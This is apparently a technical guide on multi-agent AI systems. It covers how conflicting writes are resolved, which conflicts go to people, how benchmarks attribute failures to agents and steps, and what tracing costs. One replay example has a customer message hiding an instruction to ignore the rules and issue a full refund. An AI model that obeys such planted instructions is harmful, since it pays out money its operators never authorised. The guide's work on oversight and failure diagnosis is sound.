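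An agent can also run out of retries. When 16 agents competed to write one item, the server described in *S-Bus* refused 86.9% of attempts. If every attempt has that chance of failing, an agent that stops after five attempts loses its change about half the time. The log should record that the agent stopped retrying and keep its last draft. Otherwise it will look as if the agent never proposed a change.

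### How CoAgent lets agents repair their own work

CoAgent, the system that notified B in the canary case, sits between the agents and their tools. Lyu and colleagues designed it to reach the same final state as running the agents one at a time, without making them wait for one another. It works as follows:

1. Before the agents start, CoAgent ranks them in a fixed order.
2. When an agent reads an item, CoAgent shows it the changes made so far by agents ranked before it, and hides those made by agents ranked after it. It may do this by keeping old copies of a file, by storing the result of a read after every change, or by temporarily undoing some changes.
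3. When an agent writes, the change takes effect immediately. CoAgent also adds it to a list of the item's changes, sorted by the agents' ranks instead of by time.
4. If the change affects something that an agent ranked after the writer has already read, CoAgent sends that agent a notice with the new value. The notified agent decides whether its work is affected and repairs only the parts that are. Notices never go to agents ranked before the writer.
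5. If a change arrives after one that should have followed it, CoAgent undoes the misplaced change, applies the late one and puts them in the right order. If the misplaced change had replaced the whole value, CoAgent leaves it alone and only lists the late one, since the result would be the same.

The fixed order prevents agents from correcting each other forever. Suppose x and y both start at 8. One agent must set x to half of y, and another must set y to half of x. Both read 8 and write 4. If each were then notified of the other's change, both would write 2, then 1, and so on. With a fixed order, the agent ranked first is never notified of the change to y, so it leaves x at 4. The other is notified that x is now 4, sets y to 2 and stops.

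Undoing a change often requires preparation. For example, a deleted database can be restored only if someone saved its contents first. Each CoAgent tool therefore has one part that saves whatever an undo would need, one that performs the action, and one that can reverse it. Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, cannot be reversed, so CoAgent refuses them until every agent ranked before the caller has finished.

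In the canary case, A ranked before B, so A's repair of geo triggered a notice to B. B reread geo, concluded that only the canary's image was wrong, and corrected it with one command, 6.4 seconds after A's repair.

The sorted lists, notices and repairs would give an investigator much of the record of a conflict. But CoAgent uses them to keep the run correct, and it deletes an agent's saved undo data once that agent's work is final. A team would have to copy this material to permanent storage first. The team should also save an agent's reason for dismissing a notice, because a dismissal doesn't change the shared state and would otherwise be invisible.

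### Results on ten conflicts

Lyu and colleagues tested CoAgent on five server incidents from AIOpsLab and five tasks from WorkBench, a simulated office. For each of the ten, they wrote a second task that conflicted with it, then ran each pair ten times under each method. The agents used DeepSeek v4 flash. In the table, speed and token use are averages over the ten pairs, relative to running one agent at a time, and the last column gives the time for one run of the canary case.

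| Method | Speed | Tokens | Canary case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 1× | 1× | 50.2 s |
| No coordination | About 1.5× | About 1× | 31.8 s, faulty canary |
| Locking | 1.04× | Higher | 53.1 s |
| Abort and retry | 0.93× | 1.83× | 63.7 s |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | 32.8 s |

Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended in a state that running the agents in sequence could have produced. Locking fixed most of these errors but lost nearly all the speed gained by running agents at the same time. Agents tend to read widely when they start, so two agents each held a lock that the other needed 0.81 times per run, and the software had to undo one agent's work each time. Under abort and retry, agents lost their work and started again 0.95 times per run. CoAgent's correctness was about 5 percentage points below that of running one agent at a time, because of the five trials in which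 an agent misjudged a notice.

These results come from the setting where notices should help most. In ordinary tasks with fewer conflicts, abort and retry would discard less work, so CoAgent's advantage over it would probably be smaller.

Lyu and colleagues prove that the final state matches a serial run if three assumptions hold:

- Each agent would succeed if it ran alone, whichever agents had run before it.
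- Agents change and read shared state only through registered tools that declare what they read and write, and they deal with each notice before their next action.
- A notified agent correctly judges what the change affects and repairs exactly that.

The second assumption is hard to meet because many agents work through a command line, where nothing is declared in advance. Lyu and colleagues had a separate agent build suitable tools as the others needed them, and it built 25 over 71 server tasks. Agents with these tools completed 63 of the tasks, compared with 45 for agents with an ordinary command line, so the restriction need not make agents less capable. The third assumption failed in the case of the five misjudged notices.

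Even if all three assumptions hold, the fixed order may not produce the better decision. Suppose CoAgent had ranked payment-fixer before latency-tuner. It would have told latency-tuner that the limit was now 60 seconds, and latency-tuner could have kept its own value of 10. If latency-tuner had ranked first instead, the limit could have ended at 60. Both results match a serial run, so both count as correct by this measure, even though payments fail when the limit is 10. The conflict record should therefore include the ranks and how the system assigned them.

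### Keeping every contribution

A system can resolve conflicts by keeping every agent's work instead of choosing between them. In one *S-Bus* experiment, four agents wrote to a single shared item over ten steps. When the server rejected outdated changes and let agents retry, it saved all 40 contributions in each of 479 runs. Under last-writer-wins, 10 of 40 survived in each of 480 runs. These counts follow directly from the two rules, as the paper acknowledges, so they show that the software worked but not that the results were good. Saving everything took a median of 131 seconds, compared with 38 under last-writer-wins.

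In another experiment, four agents wrote to a shared document about a financial portfolio, a patient's record or the design of a software interface. A model then judged whether the final document contradicted itself.

| Rule | Contradictory documents | Consistent documents |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection with retry | 90 of 90 (100%) | 0 |
| Last writer wins | 77 of 90 (85.6%) | 4 |

Rejection with retry let more of the agents' changes into the document, including incompatible ones. For instance, one change set the portfolio's equity share at 65% and the next set it at 60%. Last-writer-wins didn't do well either, and nobody checked the judge, GPT-4o-mini, against human judgments on this task. But it is plausible that rejection with retry did worse, because combining four agents' different answers doesn't make a coherent document. When each agent had its own item to write, the judge found no contradictions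 under either rule.

Preserving every contribution prevents work from being lost and lets an investigator see who proposed what, but it doesn't resolve conflicts between incompatible proposals. The practical solution is to keep every contribution in the history and only the chosen one in the live document. For the portfolio, the history would contain both 65% and 60%, with their authors and the reason for the choice, while the document would give only the chosen figure.

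### How well models settle conflicts

Letting an agent decide how to resolve a conflict works only if the agent can also carry out the decision. CLASHarness (Lai et al., October 2026), a benchmark of computer tasks with contradictory reports, compares tasks that only require investigating a conflict with tasks that also require fixing the problem, for example by reverting a change or revoking a permission. Across 15 models, the pass rate was 28.1% for investigating and 11.0% for fixing. In control scenarios without this difference, the rates at the same points were 19.3% and 20.4%.

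The drop is large, but with only 20 scenarios it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). Part of it may come from the scoring, since an agent had to meet every requirement to pass. The average share of requirements met fell by only 7.9 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The instructions told agents that the reports conflicted, so the benchmark does not measure how often agents notice a conflict unprompted.

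Models were worst at finishing up. They failed 58–72% of closing actions, such as releasing a shared lock or handing a task to another agent, and 83–97% of requirements that involved time limits. More reasoning helped little. Claude Opus 5 gained 1.7 points between its lowest and highest effort settings, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell from 13.5% to 3.0% because it ran out of steps. Some models needed more steps, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's score rose from 12.8% with a limit of 20 steps to 30.7% with a limit of 60.

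The software around the agents should therefore handle the closing steps. It can release a lock when an agent finishes or a time limit expires, and it can write the conflict record itself rather than rely on an agent to do so. Judging which change is right is harder to automate. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through code, still lists resolving semantic conflicts as an open problem.

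### Which conflicts to escalate

People don't always need to read every record of a refused change. In the *S-Bus* test with four agents designing a data pipeline, the server refused an average of 14 to 16 changes per run, nearly one for every change it accepted. The agents recovered by fetching the new version and trying again, so there was no decision for a person to make. A person who received an alert for each refusal would soon stop reading the alerts.

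As with dissenting answers, the system can store every conflict and show people only a few. A conflict should go to a person if any of the following is true:

- Nobody can undo one of the actions, or it has already affected people outside the system.
- The agents act for different people, or their instructions cannot all be satisfied.
- No written rule covers the conflict.
- An agent has run out of retries, or its repair has failed a test.
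- The same item keeps causing conflicts, which suggests that someone has divided the work badly.

The payment limit meets the first three conditions. The canary meets none of them if B repairs it before the release window, because one command fixes the image and the canary has not yet served anyone. The canary's record can then stay in the log.

Repeated conflicts over one item should produce a single alert with a count. The alert should list the options, each agent's evidence, the deadline for a decision and the value that applies in the meantime. In the example, the limit stayed at 10 seconds for 20 minutes, mostly while Dana was deciding. A rule that restored the last value both agents had read would have returned the limit to 30 seconds as soon as the software detected the conflict.

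Someone should also regularly read a random sample of the conflicts that were only logged, especially notices that agents dismissed. An agent that wrongly decides a change doesn't affect its work won't ask for help, so the conditions above may not catch its mistake.

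## Finding which agent caused a failure

Even a complete and reliable record of a failed run can contain hundreds of steps, several of them mistaken. An investigator has to decide which step made the run fail, either by reading the trace and judging, or by restoring the run to an earlier point, changing one step and seeing whether the run now succeeds. With either method, the answer depends on how the investigator defines "cause".

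### Definitions of the decisive step

Most research uses the definition in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Let Z = 1 for a run that fails and Z = 0 for a run that succeeds. Take a failed run τ, keep everything before step t, and replace the action that agent i took at step t with a correct one. If τ′ is the resulting run, agent i's action at step t is a decisive error when

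Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

Several actions can meet this condition. Zhang and colleagues take the earliest as the decisive step and hold its agent responsible.

The formula does not specify what happens after step t. Zhang and colleagues assume that the agents act correctly for the rest of the run. Taken literally, this makes the first mistake decisive, even if the agents soon corrected it, because the imagined run contains no mistakes. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the run continue from the corrected step. A second, unrelated mistake can then still make the run fail, so some failures have no decisive step.

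Suppose four agents handle a customer's claim for a late delivery. At step 3, a lookup agent searches for the wrong customer, notices, and searches again. At step 5, a policy agent opens an outdated policy that sets compensation at 20% instead of the current 10%. At step 20, a review agent reads a notice of the new rate but approves 20% anyway. At step 40, a payment agent issues the refund, which nobody can reverse.

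| Definition | Step | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest mistake | 3 | Lookup |
| Earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented the failure | 5 | Policy |
| Last missed chance to recover | 40 | Payment |
| Any step whose repair works | 5, 20 or 40 | Policy, review or payment |

Step 5 matters most for removing the source of the error, and step 40 for deciding where to put a final check. TraceElephant labels the step at which failure became inevitable, which here is step 40, so a method's accuracy on TraceElephant is not directly comparable with its accuracy on a benchmark that would label step 5.

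In practice, an error often enters a run before the step that human experts mark as decisive. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude reread 88 failed runs that people had already labeled, to find the step where the error first entered. In 37 of the runs, the step it identified came before the one the experts had marked.

An agent may also fail without taking any action that makes its goal unreachable. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) examined 596 failures from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers. They found such an action in only 66 cases (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent stopped while it could still have finished the job. No single action caused those failures, so the researchers labeled the step at which the agent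 stopped.

### Reading the trace

Zhang and colleagues also built the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, published in May 2025. It contains 184 failed attempts to answer questions, mostly ones that required web research. Of these, 126 come from teams that the Captain-Agent software assembled automatically and 58 from Magentic-One. The same two systems supplied most of the failures in TraceElephant. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

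Zhang and colleagues then had language models do the same job in three ways. In the first, they gave the model the whole log at once. In the second, they showed it one step at a time until it reported a mistake. In the third, they asked it which half of the log contained the mistake, then repeated the question for that half until one step remained. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

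The best results so far come from Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*. Their method works as follows:

1. A model links each step to the later steps that used its output.
2. It lists steps that may have violated the task's requirements.
3. For each of these, it traces where the step's information came from and whether later steps repeated, amplified or corrected the error.
4. It compares the candidates. For each one, it asks whether a correct alternative was possible at that point and whether that alternative would have made the run succeed.

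In one run, a web agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, an assistant compared two rankings and left out *Demon Slayer*, although the film was in the table. At step 19, the system answered five films instead of six. The links from step 12 to 16 to 19 show that the correct information reached the assistant, so the fault lies at step 16.

The table shows accuracy on Who&When with the same model, GLM-5.2, behind each method.

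| Method | Correct agent | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Repeated halving | 54.9% | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

The links account for much of the improvement. When Deng and colleagues withheld them from the final comparison but kept the same candidate steps, accuracy at identifying the step that caused the failure fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. A system that records which outputs each agent used would give an investigator many of these links without a model having to infer them.

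DeFA's advantage nearly disappears when any answer within three steps of the correct one is accepted. It then leads by only about 3 points, and with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it scores 69.0% while the simplest method scores 72.8%. This tolerance is generous, though, because the automatically assembled teams typically finished in about ten steps. In runs of 33 to 130 steps, where help would be most valuable, DeFA found the exact step only 17.2% of the time.

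Similarly, Liao and colleagues, using GPT-4o, found the exact step at fault in 50.0% of failures from the automatically assembled teams but only 32.8% of those from Magentic-One, whose runs are longer. Three newer open-weight models did worse with the same method.

Some of the remaining errors may come from the data. In Who&When, the output-only benchmark, Chen and colleagues found failures that developers could not reliably attribute. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of the benchmark's 58 Magentic-One runs, a content filter at the model's provider had stopped the orchestrator, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent wrote. At least 21 of these 26 runs are nevertheless labelled as the fault of an agent other than the orchestrator. An investigator should therefore check how a run ended before deciding which agent was at fault.

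### Injected errors and shortcuts

According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro (2026) was built by taking successful runs, introducing one error into each, and keeping only those that then failed. The step that caused each of the 12,326 failures is therefore known, and people don't have to infer it. The runs come from 15 agent frameworks and include images and video as well as text.

Accuracy is much higher on this benchmark. On a sample of 300 text runs, DeFA found the exact step in 80.3%. It found the right agent in 85.4% of the 89 runs with several scorable agents. But even the simplest method found the step in 69.7%, compared with 17.9% on Who&When with the same model. Either the labels are clearer or injected errors are easier to spot than natural ones.

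Two audits from October 2026 at least partly support the second explanation. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-counting classifier that scored each step without seeing the task or the rest of the run. They tested it on the only two text systems in Who&When Pro that record the agents' reasoning. Using only that reasoning, the classifier found the faulty step in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, which does household tasks in a text game, and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of smolagents, whose agents work by writing code. GPT-4.1, which read whole runs, found the faulty step in 58.8% of the ALFAgent runs.

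The wording of an injected error can be conspicuous. In one ALFAgent run, the agent had to put a cellphone in a desk but argued that a CD would do because both are small handheld media devices. Xu and Gao can't say whether the classifier detected traces of the injection or text in which the agent plainly states its mistake. In either case, a high score doesn't show that a method compared the step with the rest of the run.

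ALFAgent has another shortcut. Its logs contain no reasoning after the injected error, so the last step with reasoning is the faulty one in 310 of 311 runs. Xu and Gao fine-tuned four small judges on the labels, and these scored 99.7% to 100%. When the researchers filled the empty fields with plausible reasoning and left the error where it was, the judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not fine-tuned on the labels, lost 4 and 9 points.

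This result counts against methods trained on such labels more than against methods like DeFA, which prompt an existing model. Trained judges may still work well on data without the shortcut, but their benchmark scores aren't evidence that they do. The released files also contain metadata that reveals where the errors are. *BLADE* (2026) removed this metadata before testing.

Results on another benchmark, AFTraj, suggest that such shortcuts carry over poorly to natural failures. A classifier that read one turn at a time found 65.7% of injected errors but 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of injected errors and 54.5% of natural ones. The subject matter may explain some of this difference, because all the coding failures in AFTraj were injected.

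Naagarajan and Streif checked where in a run the step labeled as the cause of failure falls. Always choosing the last step, without reading the log, was correct for 67%, 88% and 96% of failures in three sets from τ-bench. Accuracy was this high because the labels marked the step at which an agent gave up, which usually comes at the end. It fell to near chance when they scored only failures in which an action had made the goal unreachable.

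The shortcut does not work for every system. Always naming the last step is right for only 12% of the Magentic-One failures in Who&When. For the automatically assembled teams, the best position rule is to name the first step, which is right 16% of the time, compared with 52% for the best published method in the audit. On Who&When Pro's text runs, Xu and Gao chose for each system whether to name the last step or the one before it. Their rule was right in 51.4% of cases overall but in under 1% for ALFAgent. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method exceeds the best position rule, which requires only the labels a benchmark already publishes.

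### When experts disagree

An answer that these benchmarks count as wrong may also be reasonable, because experts often disagree about which steps contributed to a failure. In *MP-Bench*, a benchmark from March 2026, three experts independently read 289 failed runs and marked every step that they thought had contributed to the failure. All three experts marked only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, two marked 27.8%, and one marked the remaining 56.1% (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*).

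Many of these disagreements come from different ideas of how the agents should have worked. When agents could answer a question by searching the web or by writing a program, one expert may see the decision to write a program as the first mistake, while another may accept that decision and blame a later error in the code. The experts can't settle this from the logs unless the agents' instructions specify the method.

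The percentages are shares of steps, not runs, and each expert could mark several steps in one run, so three experts could agree on the main mistake while marking different minor ones. The result shows that a list of suspicious steps depends heavily on who compiles it, but experts may still usually agree on the single most important step.

In and colleagues kept the experts' disagreement in the data and ranked each step by how many experts had marked it. They ran each model three times, ranked its answers the same way and scored how closely the two rankings matched, from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on Magentic-One and 0.79 on the automatically assembled teams, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. They conclude that earlier benchmarks underestimated models.

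That conclusion is only partly justified. Ranking steps is easier than naming one exact step, because a ranking gets credit for any step that an expert marked, so models can rank well and still fail to name the exact step. For an investigator, though, a short list is often more useful than a single name. Combining models from different companies improved the lists, and one combination of three models raised the Magentic-One score to 0.50.

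### Replaying a repair

Replay avoids the need for labels. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, test a diagnosis by applying it. A model reads a failed run, names one step and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the exact state before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue on its own. It does this five times. It also restores the same state five times and repeats the agent's original action, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without help. The score is the difference:

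score = (share of successes after the repair) − (share of successes after the original action)

In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued the refunds, but the run failed because the email to the customer was missing or incomplete. DeepSeek V4 Pro proposed a different email at step 43. After this repair, 4 of 5 continuations succeeded, compared with 1 of 5 with the original email. The score is 4/5 − 1/5 = 3/5, or +60 points.

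Other models diagnosed the same run differently:

| Model | Step | Repair | Success with repair | Success with original action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43 | Send a different email | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | Change a refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

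Two models could earn the same score for identifying different steps because the definition accepts any step where a repair works. A step that scores well is therefore a useful place to intervene, but it may not be where the error began.

The right-hand side of the table also shows why the comparison with the original action has to start at the same step. Repeating the original refund at step 42 led to success three times, probably because the agent then had to write the email again and sometimes wrote a better one. Repeating the original email at step 43 kept the faulty text. Across the benchmark, repeating the original action at a randomly chosen step led to success 27.7% of the time. Without this comparison, those recoveries would be wrongly attributed to the diagnosis.

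The benchmark contains 62 failures by small models in a simulated back office for an online shop. Canale and Soulis chose failures that recurred when the agent tried again. Of 13 models, Grok 4.7 had the highest average score, +51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 the lowest, +32.3. No difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is not reliable. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, which lowered Haiku's score by about 15 points.

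Always naming the last step as the cause does not work as a shortcut here. When Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol do this, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model, perhaps because some of them combined several mistakes and each diagnosis could change only one action.

### Diagnosis and prevention

Canale and Soulis also tested whether models that explain failures well can prevent them. A supervising model monitored each run and could replace one action, but only immediately before an irreversible step, such as a refund or an email. It was not told whether the run would fail.

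| Model | Diagnosis afterward | Live prevention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 |

GPT-6.1 Sol did significantly worse as a supervisor than as an investigator, by about 14.5 points. The differences for the other three models could be due to chance. A model that diagnoses failures well may therefore not be as good at preventing them, but a result from one model in one simulated office isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

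The restriction on when supervisors could act doesn't seem to explain the gap, because in 90% of its diagnoses GPT-6.1 Sol named a step at which it could also have intervened live. As a supervisor, it tended to act early and make the agent read something, such as a policy or an order, so the agent still had to make the later decision by itself and could repeat its mistake. After a failure, it could place its repair at the decision that had gone wrong.

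### Finding the last chance to recover

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses replay without a proposed repair. The software restores the run to just before a step, has the same agent decide again, and lets the run continue. Repeating this many times shows how often the run fails from that point. If it nearly always fails whatever the agent decides at that step, the step probably came too late to matter.

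An agent that decides again at one step must also decide again at every later step. An irrelevant early step can therefore seem important, because the rerun gives the agent another chance to avoid the real mistake. To address this, Shah chooses the latest step at which a fresh decision still has a statistically clear effect on the outcome. He calls this step the point of commitment, and it corresponds to the last missed chance to recover.

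For example, a customer sends a message with a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Rerunning the agent from the lookup may change the outcome, but only because the agent then reconsiders the refund. Rerunning it from the confirmation changes nothing, since the money has already gone. If the agent often refuses when rerun from the decision to refund, but not when rerun from the payment call, the decision is the point of commitment, though someone reading only the payment log would have picked the call.

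### What replay needs

A fair replay requires:

- the exact state of every file, database and message before the chosen step
- the agent's full context, instructions and settings, and the same version of its model
- tools that can run again without affecting anyone outside
- a test that recognizes success
- enough repetitions to separate the repair from luck

A simulated office can meet all five conditions. Before each replay, the *ReplayRCA* software repeats every recorded action and checks that every result matches the original exactly. Live systems rarely allow this, because websites and customer records change after the run, and a provider may withdraw or update the model. Shah points out that a hosted model can give different outputs for the same input even with the most predictable settings, so he measures how closely a replay matches the original.

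Tools with outside effects are the hardest part of replaying a run, because an investigator cannot undo an action such as sending an email to test whether a different one would have helped. Shah replaces such tools with imitations. The investigator could instead return the responses stored in the trace, but these cover only the calls that the agent originally made, and a repaired run may soon make a different one. Restoring the agent's own memory is often not enough either. Claude judged that it would have been sufficient in only 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues reread. In many of the others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

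Failures that happen once are harder to replay than those that recur. Canale and Soulis tried to collect new test cases from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, but in 210 attempts at their tasks, only 3 failures recurred reliably enough to be candidates. When the researchers replayed these from an early step without any repair, the agent succeeded 60–80% of the time, which left little room to show that any repair helped.

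When replay is impossible, a model can estimate what a repair would have done. Liao and colleagues use a model this way in the last stage of their method. The estimate is still a judgment from reading the trace, so an investigator shouldn't report it as an experimental result.

### When two agents share the cause

Changing one step at a time can mislead when a failure has two causes. Suppose the Research Director has to report the difference between a company's price and a competitor's. The Data Analysis Agent supplies the wrong price for the company, and the Web Research Agent supplies the wrong price for the competitor. Correcting only one of the prices leaves the answer wrong.

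In the canary case, by contrast, either agent alone could have made the canary correct. B could have reread geo's image after the repair and updated the canary, or A could have repaired the canary when its closing check listed it.

Let v be 1 if the outcome is good after a set of corrections and 0 if it is bad. The four possible replays give:

| Corrections | Price comparison | Canary |
|---|---|---|
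| Neither agent | 0 | 0 |
| First agent only | 0 | 1 |
| Second agent only | 0 | 1 |
| Both agents | 1 | 1 |

In the price comparison, a replay that corrects only one agent's mistake doesn't change the outcome, so both agents seem blameless. In the canary case, correcting either agent fully repairs the outcome, so each seems 100% responsible, for a total of 200%. An investigator who stops after the first successful replay would blame whichever agent they tested first.

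The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, takes account of both agents. It adds the corrections one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes. With two agents there are two orders, so the first agent's share is:

½ × [v(first) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(second)]

For the price comparison, the first agent's share is ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½. For the canary, it is ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½. The second agent's share is also ½ in both cases.

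| | Effect of correcting each agent alone | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|
| Both must be corrected | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| Correcting either suffices | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |

The shares add up to 1, but they are the same in both cases even though the repairs differ. The company has to fix both agents to get its price comparison right, while one change would have saved the canary. A report should therefore give the result of every replay as well as the shares.

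Shah tested the calculation on a simulated run that fails only if two steps both go wrong, so correcting either one prevents the failure. Each step goes wrong 30% of the time when the software redraws it. With both steps redrawn, the run fails 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so the two original mistakes together raised the risk of failure by 91 percentage points. Each step's exact share is 45.5 points. Shah's estimates were 44 and 45 points, with almost nothing for a third, irrelevant step.

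Single-step replay exaggerates the effects in the same run. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, and lowers the failure rate by 91 percentage points. Redrawing only the second lowers it by 70. These reductions add up to 161 points, although the rate can't fall by more than 100. Shah did not test the case in which both steps need correction, or any real failure with a known division of responsibility.

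The number of combinations doubles with each added agent or step. Two agents require four combinations and ten require 1,024, and each combination must be run several times. Shah's software therefore samples random orders and stops at a fixed budget, which makes the shares less precise. An investigator can also reduce the work by reading the trace first and replaying only the steps that look suspicious.

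## Limiting the cost in speed, storage and privacy

Investigators would like a team to record every agent's inputs in full and keep them indefinitely, because nobody knows in advance which run will fail. Recording everything slows the system only slightly, and careful storage keeps the volume manageable. Privacy is the harder problem, because the text needed to explain an agent's mistake is often about someone who never agreed to have it stored.

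### Speed

In *AgentSight*, a coding agent did three tasks with and without the operating-system tracer running. With the tracer, writing code took 4.9% longer, studying a repository 3.4% longer and compiling a program 0.4% longer, for an average slowdown of 2.9%.

Each figure comes from three runs with the tracer and three without, which is few for such variable work. In *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent the same requests twice with the same random seed, and the number of model calls per request still differed by 70% or more on average. Variation of that size could easily hide or exaggerate a 3% slowdown. Their tool, XPerf, records the model's input and output text and the times of all model and tool calls. Its tracer added 0.1% to the time per request. XPerf doesn't store the arguments of tool calls,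 so tracing in enough detail for an investigation would add somewhat more time.

Low figures are plausible because an agent spends most of its time waiting for a model, and the software can write its records during that time. However, a crash destroys any records still in memory. The software should therefore confirm that the record has been saved before it takes an irreversible action, such as making a payment.

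Checking an action before it happens can add far more delay than recording it, especially if the check needs a model. *TraceGrant* (2026) describes a security system that added about one model call per task and lengthened tasks by 32% on one benchmark and 41% on another. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that fixed checks on the recorded origins of an agent's data took under 10 milliseconds per run, while a model judge took 1.2 seconds per decision. Its full system sent only 3.1% of decisions to the judge, which brought the average delay to 73 milliseconds per run. A team with slow tracing should first find out whether the delay comes from the records or from checks that run alongside them.

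### A storage estimate

Suppose a company runs 20 agents that each complete 10 tasks a day, and each task takes 50 model calls. The first call contains 4,000 tokens of instructions and background, and each call adds 1,000 tokens to the context, made up of the model's output and a tool's result. A token takes about four bytes.

The simplest trace stores the whole context at every call. Since the context grows by 1,000 tokens each time, the 50 inputs contain:

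50 × 4,000 + 1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 49) = 1,425,000 tokens, or 5.7 MB

The whole task contains only 54,000 tokens of distinct text, including what the last call adds. The software can store each block once and keep a list of references for each call to the blocks in its context. The text then takes 216 KB, and the 32-byte references add about 41 KB.

| | Whole context at every call | Each block once |
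|---|---|---|
| One task of 50 calls | 5.7 MB | 0.26 MB |
| One task of 100 calls | 21.4 MB | 0.58 MB |
| One day (200 tasks of 50 calls) | 1.1 GB | 51 MB |
| Six months | 209 GB | 9.4 GB |

Doubling the length of a task nearly quadruples the size of the trace in the middle column but only about doubles it in the right-hand one. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month, even 209 GB costs only about $4 a month. The estimate leaves out images and the copies of files and databases needed for a replay, which can be much larger than the text.

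In *The Hidden Footprint*, Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured what eight agent frameworks leave on disk. The agents answered five questions about ten documents totaling 600 KB. Among the configurations that kept records and answered everything correctly, the data left per task ranged from 0.32 MB with CrewAI to 5.10 MB with LangGraph. Much of the difference came from repetition, since LangGraph stored text from the documents about eight times. In a test where an agent read one 2 KB status file 200 times, LangGraph left 323 MB.

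Storing more data did not necessarily make it possible to reconstruct more. OpenAI's Agents SDK kept 0.33 MB per task and LangGraph kept 5.10 MB, and either was enough to rebuild the conversation history behind each model call. CrewAI stored about as much as OpenAI's SDK but didn't separate one call from another. Three of the six frameworks that preserved the full history kept the agent's standing instructions only in the program's code, so an investigator would also need the version of the code that was running at the time.

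Yu and colleagues shrank the records by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7 by storing each large block only once, and the records still passed all their restoration tests. They also measured a working system that prepares supply-chain quotes. Its median task left 715 KB of data, but one task in ten left more than about 81 MB, so a team that plans storage around a typical task will run out of space sooner than it expects.

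### Sampling

Many tracing systems save space by keeping only a sample of their traces. Google did this in Dapper, which followed requests across its data centers. According to *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (2010), sampling was key to the system's success, along with limiting the tracing code to a few common libraries. Acolyer's summary, *Dapper, A Large Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure*, explains that storing every trace would have taken too much storage and network traffic and slowed the applications too much.

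If a system samples traces by keeping each with a probability of 10%, an engineer can count every retained trace as ten and get a fair estimate of how many requests failed. Sampling works badly for investigating conflicts, however, because an investigator needs the traces of both agents. If the system decides separately whether to keep each trace, it keeps both with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

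| Share of traces kept | Both sides of a conflict | One side only | Neither side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 95% | 90% | 9.5% | 0.25% |

At a 10% sampling rate, an investigator who finds any trace of a conflict will usually find only one side of it. In the canary case, B's trace alone would show an accurate copy of geo's image, but not when or why geo changed afterward. To keep both sides of 90% of conflicts, a team must keep about 95% of all traces, which saves almost nothing.

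The flag in W3C's traceparent header only partly solves this. An orchestrator can use it to tell its sub-agents that it is recording the run, so that they record their parts too. But agents A and B had separate runs, so neither would have received the other's flag. Software could instead keep every run that touches the disputed item, geo, but an agent often doesn't know at the start which items it will touch.

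A better method is to choose after the run. The software records everything, holds it for a while, and then keeps every trace that touched a conflict plus a random tenth of the others. If 5% of runs touch a conflict, the share it keeps is:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5%

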